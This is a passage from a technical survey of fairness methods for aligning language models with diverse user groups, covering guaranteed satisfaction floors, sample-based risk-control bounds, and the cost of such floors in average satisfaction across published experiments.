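A floor of 0.5 for B requires a multiplier of about 0.43. But this calculation uses the true utilities, and a developer has only estimates. Latham and Moharrami therefore also give a conservative version. From the comparisons, they compute a margin ε such that, with high probability, every estimated r₂ is within ε of the truth. The algorithm then works as follows:

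1. Raise the floor from J to J + ε.
2. If the policy with λ = 0 already meets the raised floor, return it.
3. Otherwise, find one value of λ that is high enough to meet the raised floor, and use zero as the value that is too low.
4. Test the midpoint, replace whichever end it matches, and repeat.
5. Return the policy at the upper end, which always meets the raised floor.

With ε = 0.05, the algorithm aims for 0.55, as in the last row of the table, and B's true utility is then at least 0.5. If no policy reaches the raised floor, the algorithm stops without returning one. This would happen here with a floor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.15, because B's utility can't exceed 1.

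### What the certificate covers

Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee applies to an expectation over a fixed mix of prompts. It doesn't cover individual prompts or responses, or a different mix. For example, in the last row of the table, B still gets the short answer, which is worth nothing to B, on 12% of requests.

The floor also needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't provide. One solution is to require the protected group to gain at least a set amount over the reference model, since any constant added to the rewards cancels out of the difference. But this protects the group much less if the reference model served it badly.

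The margin ε can be too large to be useful. In the paper's main formula, it is proportional to 2 + e^(2M) + e^(−2M), where M is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's parameters. This factor is 9.5 when M is 1 and about 22,000 when M is 5. In the paper's experiment on real data, the fitted parameters had size about 116, so the factor exceeds 10^100 and the formula gives no guarantee.

That experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons of chatbot responses, each labeled separately for which response was safer and which was more helpful. The policy chose between two responses per prompt, maximizing safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. On about 7,000 test examples, the average helpfulness score was −0.629, above the floor of −0.647. The reference policy had missed the floor by 0.24 on the training data. However, the same fitted reward model was used to set the floor, train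 the policy and score the result, so the test couldn't reveal errors in that model. The two labels also describe qualities of a response, not the wishes of two groups of people.

With several protected groups, one policy has to meet every floor at once. In the running example, a policy can meet floors of 0.6 for both A and B. Adding a margin of 0.05 raises each floor to 0.65, which is impossible because no shared lottery gives both groups more than 0.636.

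### Testing 300 users

A developer can check a floor without trusting the reward model or knowing how training went. Fix the policy, draw 300 users at random and measure how well it serves each of them. Suppose nobody falls below the floor. If 1% or more of all users were below it, each draw would miss them with a probability of at most 0.99, and all 300 draws would miss them with a probability of at most

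0.99^300 = 0.049.

If none of 300 randomly sampled users is below the floor, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all users are below it. Statisticians call this test distribution-free because it assumes nothing about how utilities vary between users. Showing that fewer than a fraction p of users are below the floor takes a sample of about 3/p users, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. To allow one user in the sample to be below the floor and still claim the 1% limit, a developer needs to sample 473 users instead of 300.

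The sample must come from the people the model will serve. Current users may not represent them, because badly served people may already have left, as happens in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of user retention. If the developer scores each person on 20 requests, the test gives an upper bound on how many users would score below the floor on 20 such requests. A user whose long-run average is slightly below the floor may still pass by luck.

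Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. If a developer tests 20 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. It also lets a developer keep checking as users and prompts change. Testing a fresh sample every week for a year requires 692 users a week to keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%.

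### Groups that nobody named

The 300-user test also protects unlabelled groups if they are large enough. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone in the sample gets at least 0.5. At worst, 1% of all users get 0 and they all belong to the same group. If that group's share of users is s, its average utility is at least 0.5 × (1 − 0.01/s).

| Group's share of users | Lowest possible average after testing 300 users | After testing 3,000 |
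|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.475 | 0.498 |

These figures are limits on CVaR, the average loss in the worst-off fraction of users, where loss is 1 minus utility. They hold for every group of a given size at once, with 95% confidence.

The calculation uses only the worst result in the sample. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, use all the results. They rely on the fact that, when losses vary continuously, the fraction of the population with a loss no higher than the i-th smallest of n sampled losses follows a known distribution, Beta(i, n − i + 1), whatever the losses look like. Their method has four steps:

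1. Sort the sampled losses.
2. For each one, compute a fraction of the population that almost certainly has a loss no higher than that. Set these fractions low enough for all of them to be correct together with 95% confidence.
3. Build the worst distribution consistent with them, giving anyone beyond the largest sampled loss the highest loss possible.
4. Read off the quantile or CVaR of interest.

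Because the fractions are all correct together, an auditor can choose which quantile to report after seeing the data.

The bounds are looser in the tail, where there are few examples. In a test on labelling objects in photographs, the best method guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.055, and the actual average was 0.048. For CVaR, the best bound was 0.419 and the actual value was 0.207. A cruder inequality gave a CVaR bound of 1.0, the highest loss possible. Snell and colleagues also applied their bounds separately to two groups of families in a school-admissions dataset, to bound the loss of the worst-served members of each group.

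### Bounds for language models

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) use these bounds to choose a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. In their main test, they wanted at least 92.5% of responses to score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, with 95% confidence. They tried 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries, kept the prompts whose upper bounds met the requirement, and chose the most helpful of those. The most helpful of all 20 prompts failed the requirement. With it, the chatbot's response at the 92.5th percentile for toxicity suggested bombing a roller coaster.

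The sample consisted of queries, so the same few people could receive most of the 7.5% of responses that may exceed the limit. A guarantee about users requires sampling users and combining each person's results first, as in CVaR training.

Zollo and colleagues also extend the method to a new mix of queries. They estimate how much more common each kind of query is in the new mix, resample the scored queries to match, and widen the bound to allow for errors in the estimate. They used 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The median toxicity on the hostile queries was 0.00083. The uncorrected bound of 0.00078 was too low. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was more than 18 times the true value. The correction assumes that the loss for a given query stays the same. That is plausible for toxicity,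 but new users can ask the same questions as old users and want different answers. In that case, reweighting the old users' queries won't help unless it also accounts for who is asking.

Human ratings cost too much to collect for every response, so a deployed system has to rely on automatic scores. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a sample of human ratings to set a cutoff for those scores. For each sampled prompt, they generate several responses and find the worst human rating among the responses that pass a cutoff. They then choose the most permissive cutoff for which an upper bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings stays within the limit. In use, the system generates responses until one passes, or declines to answer. If a developer collected the ratings from members of a protected group, the cutoff would limit harm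 as those members judge it.

The guarantee holds even when the automatic score disagrees badly with the ratings, but the system then has to generate more responses. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit. It also requires direct ratings rather than comparisons, and new prompts that resemble the rated ones. The test used 10,000 prompts, but toxicity classifiers produced both the "human" and the automatic scores.

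The first of these limits appears with small samples. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on image and text classifiers with 200 calibration examples. It kept the average loss of the worst fifth of cases within the limit in about 84% of trials, short of the 90% target. Their replacement did so in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. The older methods met the target every time, but with much larger unused margins. The replacement uses the calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into bins. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, every possible set of bin counts is equally likely. For example, two calibration losses and two new cases give three bins and six possible sets of counts, each with probability 1/6. The method assigns each new case the highest loss in its bin, computes the CVaR for many random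 sets of counts, and takes a high percentile of the results as the bound.

### How uncertain the rewards are

When a reward model stands in for users' judgements, a developer needs to know how far its scores could be wrong. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for those scores. In their model, a person with characteristics c prefers response t to t′ with probability

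σ(a(c) · [r(t) − r(t′)]),

where r is a reward that everyone shares and a(c) measures how reliably that person's choices follow it. They fitted both parts to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so there was no reason to prefer either based on the scores. For two cocktail recipes that scored 1.445 and −0.101, the interval was entirely above zero, from 0.38 to 2.71. These intervals treat the errors in the two scores as independent, although both scores come from the same fitted parameters. When two responses are similar, the errors largely cancel in the difference, and the correct interval would be narrower.

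Liu, Lu and Sun also change best-of-N sampling to pick the response with the highest lower confidence limit. With 128 candidates for each of 805 prompts, the chosen responses averaged 249.7 on a separate reward model, compared with 244.3 for ordinary best-of-N.

The same idea could change which group a max-min method protects. If A's estimated utility is 0.66 ± 0.01 and B's is 0.70 ± 0.10, A has the lower estimate, but B's confidence interval extends lower, to 0.60 compared with 0.65 for A. This use requires a separate reward for each group, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun allow people to differ in reliability but not in what they want. A person who consistently prefers the opposite of everyone else gets a negative a(c), which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. A narrow interval around the shared reward would therefore not show how well a response serves that person.

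### More groups and smaller groups

To claim that fewer than 1% of the members of every named group are below the floor, a developer has to repeat the 300-user test in each group. With K groups, the Bonferroni correction limits each test's chance of error to 0.05/K. The table assumes that the groups are equal in size and don't overlap. Its third column is for a floor on a group's average utility instead. It shows how many members must be sampled to keep the sample average from overstating the true average by more than 0.05, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for quantities between 0 and 1.

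| Number of groups | Members per group, to limit failures to 1% | Members per group, to check the average | Total users for the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 600 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 1,060 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 757 | 1,521 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 1,981 | 986,000 |

The number of members needed per group grows only with the logarithm of K, but the developer has to find that many in every group. The bound for GLHF follows the same pattern. If a group makes up 0.1% of users and the developer can recognize its members only after sampling them, finding 299 members means sampling about 299,000 users. Recruiting members directly avoids most of that sampling, but only for groups the developer already knows about.

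Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impossible as the number of characteristics grows. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define about a million combinations. Each combination would need 1,678 members, or about 1.8 billion people in total, and many combinations may not have 1,678 members anywhere.

### Why no test covers every individual

Zollo and colleagues caution that their guarantees don't extend to each individual. More data would not remove this limit. Suppose a model has a million users and serves exactly one of them below the floor. A random sample of 300 users will miss that person 99.97% of the time, and the results will then look the same as if everyone were served well. Any test that passes a population with no failures will therefore almost always pass this one too. To have a 95% chance of catching the one failure, the developer would have to test 950,000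 users. Even that would not show how well the model will serve people who join later, or how well it will handle the tested users' next requests.

A sample can show that nobody is below the floor if we add an assumption about users. Suppose every user belongs to a type, all members of a type are served equally well, and every type makes up at least 1% of users. A single failing type would then put at least 1% of users below the floor, so finding nobody below it in a sample of 300 would be enough for 95% confidence. But the same sample can't confirm the assumption, because it would probably include no one from a type that makes up only 0.1% of users.

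## What a floor costs in average satisfaction

The loss from a floor is the highest average utility any policy can reach minus the average utility of the policy with the floor. The average weights each group by its share of users. In the running example, always giving the short answer x averages 0.8 and the max-min lottery averages 0.636, so the loss is 0.164. This loss can't be negative, since no policy beats the best average. A paper that reports a higher average after protecting the worst-off group must have used a different baseline or a different average.

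### What makes a floor expensive

A floor lowers average satisfaction more when the minority is smaller. The max-min lottery gives everyone 0.636 whatever the group sizes, while average satisfaction under x rises as group B, who want the derivation y, shrinks.

| B's share of users | Best policy for the average | Its average | Max-min average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | z | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.014 |
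| 20% | x | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.164 |
| 5% | x | 0.950 | 0.636 | 0.314 |
| 1% | x | 0.990 | 0.636 | 0.354 |

Each member of B gains 0.636, and each member of A loses 0.364. There are four members of A for every member of B when B is 20% of users, and nineteen when B is 5%.

A floor also reduces average satisfaction more when the compromise is poor. If the intermediate answer z were worth only 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B, no lottery could do better for the worse-off group than a coin toss between x and y. The best floor would then be 0.5 instead of 0.636, and with B at 20% of users, it would reduce average satisfaction by 0.3, almost twice the loss with the better compromise.

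The last increases in a floor can lower average satisfaction the most per unit. Up to a floor of 0.6, the developer only has to mix x with z, and each 0.1 of floor lowers the average by 0.02. A higher floor requires some y, which A values at 0, and the average then falls six times as fast. The final 0.036 of the floor accounts for more than a quarter of the total loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rate of loss never falls as a floor rises when utilities are linear in the features of a response. They also show that this rate equals the extra weight the protected people need in the average. In the example, it is 0.2 up to a floor of 0.6 and 1.2 above that. Adding either figure to B's original weight of 0.2 and rescaling gives B 1/3 or 7/11 of the total weight, the thresholds at which DRO changed its choice.

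### When the measured cost is zero or negative

A floor doesn't lower average satisfaction if one answer satisfies both groups. The film reviews in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment could be both positive and short, so a policy that truly maximized the average would have written such reviews without any max-min objective. A group-conditioned policy can also avoid conflict between the groups by answering each one differently, which is why the average didn't fall in the coffee study.

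A badly trained baseline can make the measured cost negative even when the true cost is large. Suppose 70% of users value option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, while the other 30% value option 1 at 0 and option 2 at 5. Pooled training favours option 1, which wins 51% of comparisons and gives an average satisfaction of 0.7. The max-min lottery picks option 1 five times out of six and gives every user an expected satisfaction of 0.83, so the floor appears to raise the average by 0.13. But always choosing option 2 would give an average of 1.5, so the true cost of the floor is 0.67.

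Spreading probability across options can also protect the average when a developer doesn't know how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people rank a above b, 40% rank b above a, and each person's two utilities add up to 1. If the majority is nearly indifferent and the minority cares strongly, the average utility is about 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b, so always choosing a achieves only 43% of the best average. Choosing a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 achieves at least about 66% of the best average, whatever the utilities are. But if the majority cares strongly and the minority is nearly indifferent, this lottery lowers the average to 0.56, from the 0.8 that always choosing a would give.

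*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues) uses this idea in a voting rule that first looks for a representative set of alternatives, one in which as many people as possible have an option they rank highly. With m alternatives, the rule's average satisfaction falls short of the best possible by at most a factor that grows as √m, the slowest growth possible. For rules that don't randomize, the factor grows as m². This result supports fairness as a way to protect average satisfaction when the developer doesn't know how strongly people hold their preferences, and the argument weakens as the developer learns more about that.

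A reported average may give each group equal weight, regardless of its size. In the running example, this average is 0.5 under x and 0.636 under the max-min lottery. Switching from x to the lottery would therefore appear as a gain of 0.136, even though it lowers average satisfaction across users by 0.164.

### Checking the published comparisons

Equal weighting explains part of the apparent gain from MaxMin-RLHF. When the two groups count equally, its win rate averages 5.4 points higher than that of the model trained on a 6:1 mix, across the three pairs of groups that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. The advantage falls to 2.7 points when the majority counts six times as much. The remaining advantage could come from a poor baseline or, because the test was small, from chance.

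*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports a larger gain. Separating preference groups during reward learning raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. If accuracy here means predicting which of two responses a person prefers, the pooled baseline did worse than random guessing. Separate reward models also avoid the compromise between groups that a single shared response has to make.

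*APPA* (2026) compares three objectives for training one model to match how different groups answer survey questions. One maximizes the average reward across groups, and another maximizes the lowest. The third, APPA, gives more weight to groups with low past rewards. A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. APPA goes back to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

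When the task was to predict the spread of opinion in each country, APPA had both the highest average and the highest minimum for all three language models. With exact optimization, APPA could not have beaten the objective that maximizes the average on that measure, or the objective that maximizes the minimum on that one, so those two objectives must have trained less successfully. This is good evidence for adjusting weights gradually, but it doesn't show how much average satisfaction is lost by guaranteeing a minimum.

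A trade-off did appear when Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers on behalf of US demographic groups. Training on the minimum gave a lowest group score of 0.294 and an average of 0.434, while APPA scored 0.285 and 0.499. Training on the minimum therefore scored 0.009 higher for the worst-off group and 0.065 lower on average. The groups overlap (a white Protestant Republican man belongs to at least four), so converting these figures to a population average would require data on individuals. The scores also measure agreement with another model's predictions of survey answers, which is only an indirect measure of users' satisfaction.

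Group DRO's small loss of average accuracy on photographs is also a poor guide to how much a floor would lower average satisfaction, because every photograph has a right answer.

### The warehouse simulation

Alamdari and colleagues compared several objectives in the simulation from the first section. Each of five warehouses can be normal, at risk or having an incident, and an inspector can return one at a time to normal. Agents lose points when an incident occurs at a warehouse they care about. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor, which ranged from 0.25 to 5 when there were five agents.

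In one scenario, five agents each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents cared about random and often overlapping sets of warehouses. The utilitarian rule maximized the sum of raw returns. The egalitarian rule maximized the lowest raw return, then the second lowest, and so on. Borda chose the policy with the highest average rank across agents, and max-quantile chose the one with the highest minimum rank.

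The table uses each agent's returns, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A lower Gini index means more equality, and higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

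The egalitarian rule did poorly because it compared raw returns, so an agent with a large penalty multiplier looks worst-off even when the inspector is already serving it well. Suppose the agents at two warehouses lose 100 and 400 points respectively when an incident occurs, and each agent's expected loss is its full penalty times the fraction of time the inspector is away. The inspector equalizes these losses by spending 20% of the time at the first warehouse and 80% at the second. Each agent's expected loss is then 80 points, but the first gets only 20% of its possible benefit while the second gets 80%.

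This example also shows that the effect of equal visits on the average depends on the unit. Sending the inspector only to the second warehouse minimizes the total loss, at 100 points, and equal visits raise it to 250. In rescaled returns, however, both arrangements have the same average, 0.5.

With ten agents, the egalitarian rule was no more equal than the utilitarian one and had lower Nash welfare. The agents' interests overlapped, so visiting one warehouse helped several of them, which had already reduced inequality under the utilitarian rule. Max-quantile was more equal than Borda, and its Nash welfare was lower by only about one standard error. Alamdari and colleagues also chart each agent's rescaled return and note that the utilitarian rule achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one agent.

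### Ratings and choices by real people

The most direct test is to let people rate responses chosen under different objectives. Bakker and colleagues did this in 2022 in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted candidate statements of agreement. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and the system picked the one with the highest average, product or minimum of these predictions, depending on the objective. The members then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

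Statements chosen under one objective did not reliably score better on that objective than statements chosen under another. In the only comparison with a clear difference, statements chosen for a high average rating had a higher minimum rating than those chosen for a high minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing for the average had already pleased the dissenters, so the objectives selected much the same statements. There was often little conflict to resolve, because everyone in the group was on the same side of about half the questions in their main evaluation.

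Prediction errors may also have hurt the minimum more than the average. If five people would agree with a statement equally, and the reward model makes an independent, normally distributed error for each, the random error in the predicted minimum is about 1.5 times the error in the predicted average. A system that picks statements by the minimum is therefore more likely to pick one because of random error than a system that picks by the average.

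With errors of this kind, caution can even improve the average. Zou and colleagues' decoding method, DARC, also favours responses that raters agree about, and new raters gave its choices a higher average rating than responses chosen by average rating alone. This may be because the response with the highest average among a few raters probably scored well partly because of who happened to rate it, and agreement between raters gives some protection against that.

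Fairness rules for group recommendations can also score well on average satisfaction. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), participants rated group recommendations made by different rules on a satisfaction scale from −3 to 3. A fairness rule had the highest mean, 0.70, followed by a system in which a language model picked the rule for each group, at 0.68. These means don't show how satisfied the worst-off person was.

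Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to calculate how much floors would lower average welfare. They fitted a separate set of preferences to each of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, which contains comparisons of chatbot responses from five countries. They measured each person's welfare relative to a coin toss between the two responses. Maximizing average welfare left some people worse off than the coin toss, as did standard pooled training.

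They then maximized average welfare subject to a floor for every person. As they raised the floor toward the coin-toss level, the average fell by a growing amount. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of this loss, and removing one of them would have made nearly everyone else better off. In the running example, the loss likewise grows as the minority shrinks.

The researchers also tested random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one user drawn at random and so guarantees each of n users 1/n of their own possible range. The table gives the average welfare lost under this method, as a percentage of the best average welfare, in four sets of human choices. The majority margin measures how lopsided people's votes were.

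| Subject of the choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The rule reduces average satisfaction more where people disagree more. For chatbot responses the loss is 26%, which is too much for a guaranteed minimum that is close to zero in a population of thousands. Setting a floor and maximizing the average subject to it is a better use of the same data.

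These results are calculated from fitted preferences, and nobody rated the resulting policies. For chatbot responses, the fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices, so a person's actual welfare may be below the floor even when their calculated welfare is above it.

The responses people compare can also hide the conflict. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard training methods did poorly at learning differences in values from PRISM, a dataset with demographically balanced raters, because the responses were too alike. If the data for the running example contained only rewordings of x, every policy would give B nothing, and a floor would appear neither to lower average satisfaction nor to help the worst-off.

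*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that compares finished models and recruited 23,404 people across 22 demographic strata in the United Kingdom and the United States. Data like these let researchers compare models by their worst group rating as well as their average. But recruitment quotas can give a stratum a larger share of the sample than of the population, so a plain average over participants may need reweighting before researchers can use it to estimate how much a floor lowers average satisfaction.

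### Choosing a point between the extremes

A developer who finds that max-min lowers average satisfaction too much can choose a method that gives the worst-off group less protection. The table shows the results of applying several methods from earlier sections to the running example, with B at 20% of users. The mixing weight χ applies to the lowest group utility, and 1 − χ applies to the population average.

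| Objective | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Power mean, p = 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Average, with a floor of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Mixing weight χ from 0.17 to 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
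| CVaR level α from 0.31 to 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Max-min | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The power mean moves gradually from x toward z. CVaR and mixing weights jump between x, z and the max-min lottery, so a small change in the setting can have no effect or move B from 0 to 0.6.

The methods differ most when the groups change size. If the developer has chosen χ = 0.25, which selects z, and B then shrinks from 20% of users to 5%, the policy switches to x and B gets nothing. CVaR at α = 0.2, which had selected the max-min lottery, also switches to x. Under Nash welfare, B's utility falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A fixed floor of 0.5 still gives B 0.5, but the resulting loss in average satisfaction rises from 0.10 to 0.21. A fixed floor therefore suits a developer who has promised users a minimum, while a fixed weight suits one who has decided how much average satisfaction to give up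 for a gain to the worst-off.

To help choose the level of the floor, a developer can raise it step by step, record how much average satisfaction falls, and stop before the average drops sharply. In the running example, that level is 0.6. This method requires utilities that are comparable between groups, for the reasons the warehouse simulation illustrates.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several other levels for the floor. One is the welfare a person would get from a coin toss between the two responses, which is always attainable because the model could toss the coin itself. Another limits each person's loss, relative to the coin toss, to a small percentage of the most they could have gained. A third is the max-min value, with the average used to choose among the policies that reach it. This avoids the waste that plain max-min allows when several policies have the same minimum.

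They also describe a constraint based on "public spirit", in which people accept a personal loss if it brings enough benefit to everyone. With public spirit γ between 0 and 1, a change from some reference policy is acceptable to a person if

(1 − γ) · (their loss) ≤ γ · (gain in the population average).

In the running example, moving from z to x lowers the satisfaction of each member of B by 0.6 and raises the average by 0.12. B's members would accept the move only if γ were at least 0.83. Someone still has to choose γ, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that every such setting gives power to whoever controls it. Standard pooled training already involves such a choice, because the people who supply the comparisons determine the weights.

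Developers face a similar trade-off when they buy human feedback. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and lets an AI model guess the rest. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Here a person's utility U measures how accurate their labels are, and the developer maximizes

Σ w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ,

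where w_i is person i's weight and ε is a small positive constant. At ρ = 1 and equal weights this is the average. Lower values of ρ favour people with inaccurate labels, and a sufficiently negative ρ leads to the max-min allocation if that allocation is unique. At ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave a group with very inaccurate labels even when the budget could have covered all of that group's comparisons. They also prove that, for any attainable set of minimum averages for non-overlapping groups, there are weights for which at least one of the best allocations meets every minimum, though other allocations can tie with it. In the running example, x, z and every mixture of them tie when B's weight is exactly 1/3, so B could get anything from 0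 to 0.6. To secure exactly 0.5, the developer must impose the floor directly or break the tie another way, such as with a KL penalty.

Tests on four collections of synthetic personas set ρ to −5 and doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas. Collecting true labels for 20% of comparisons then closed 75–86% of the gap in average prediction quality between a policy trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. Favouring badly represented people therefore still allowed most of the possible average gain, though the preferences were simulated and prediction quality was used as a proxy for satisfaction.
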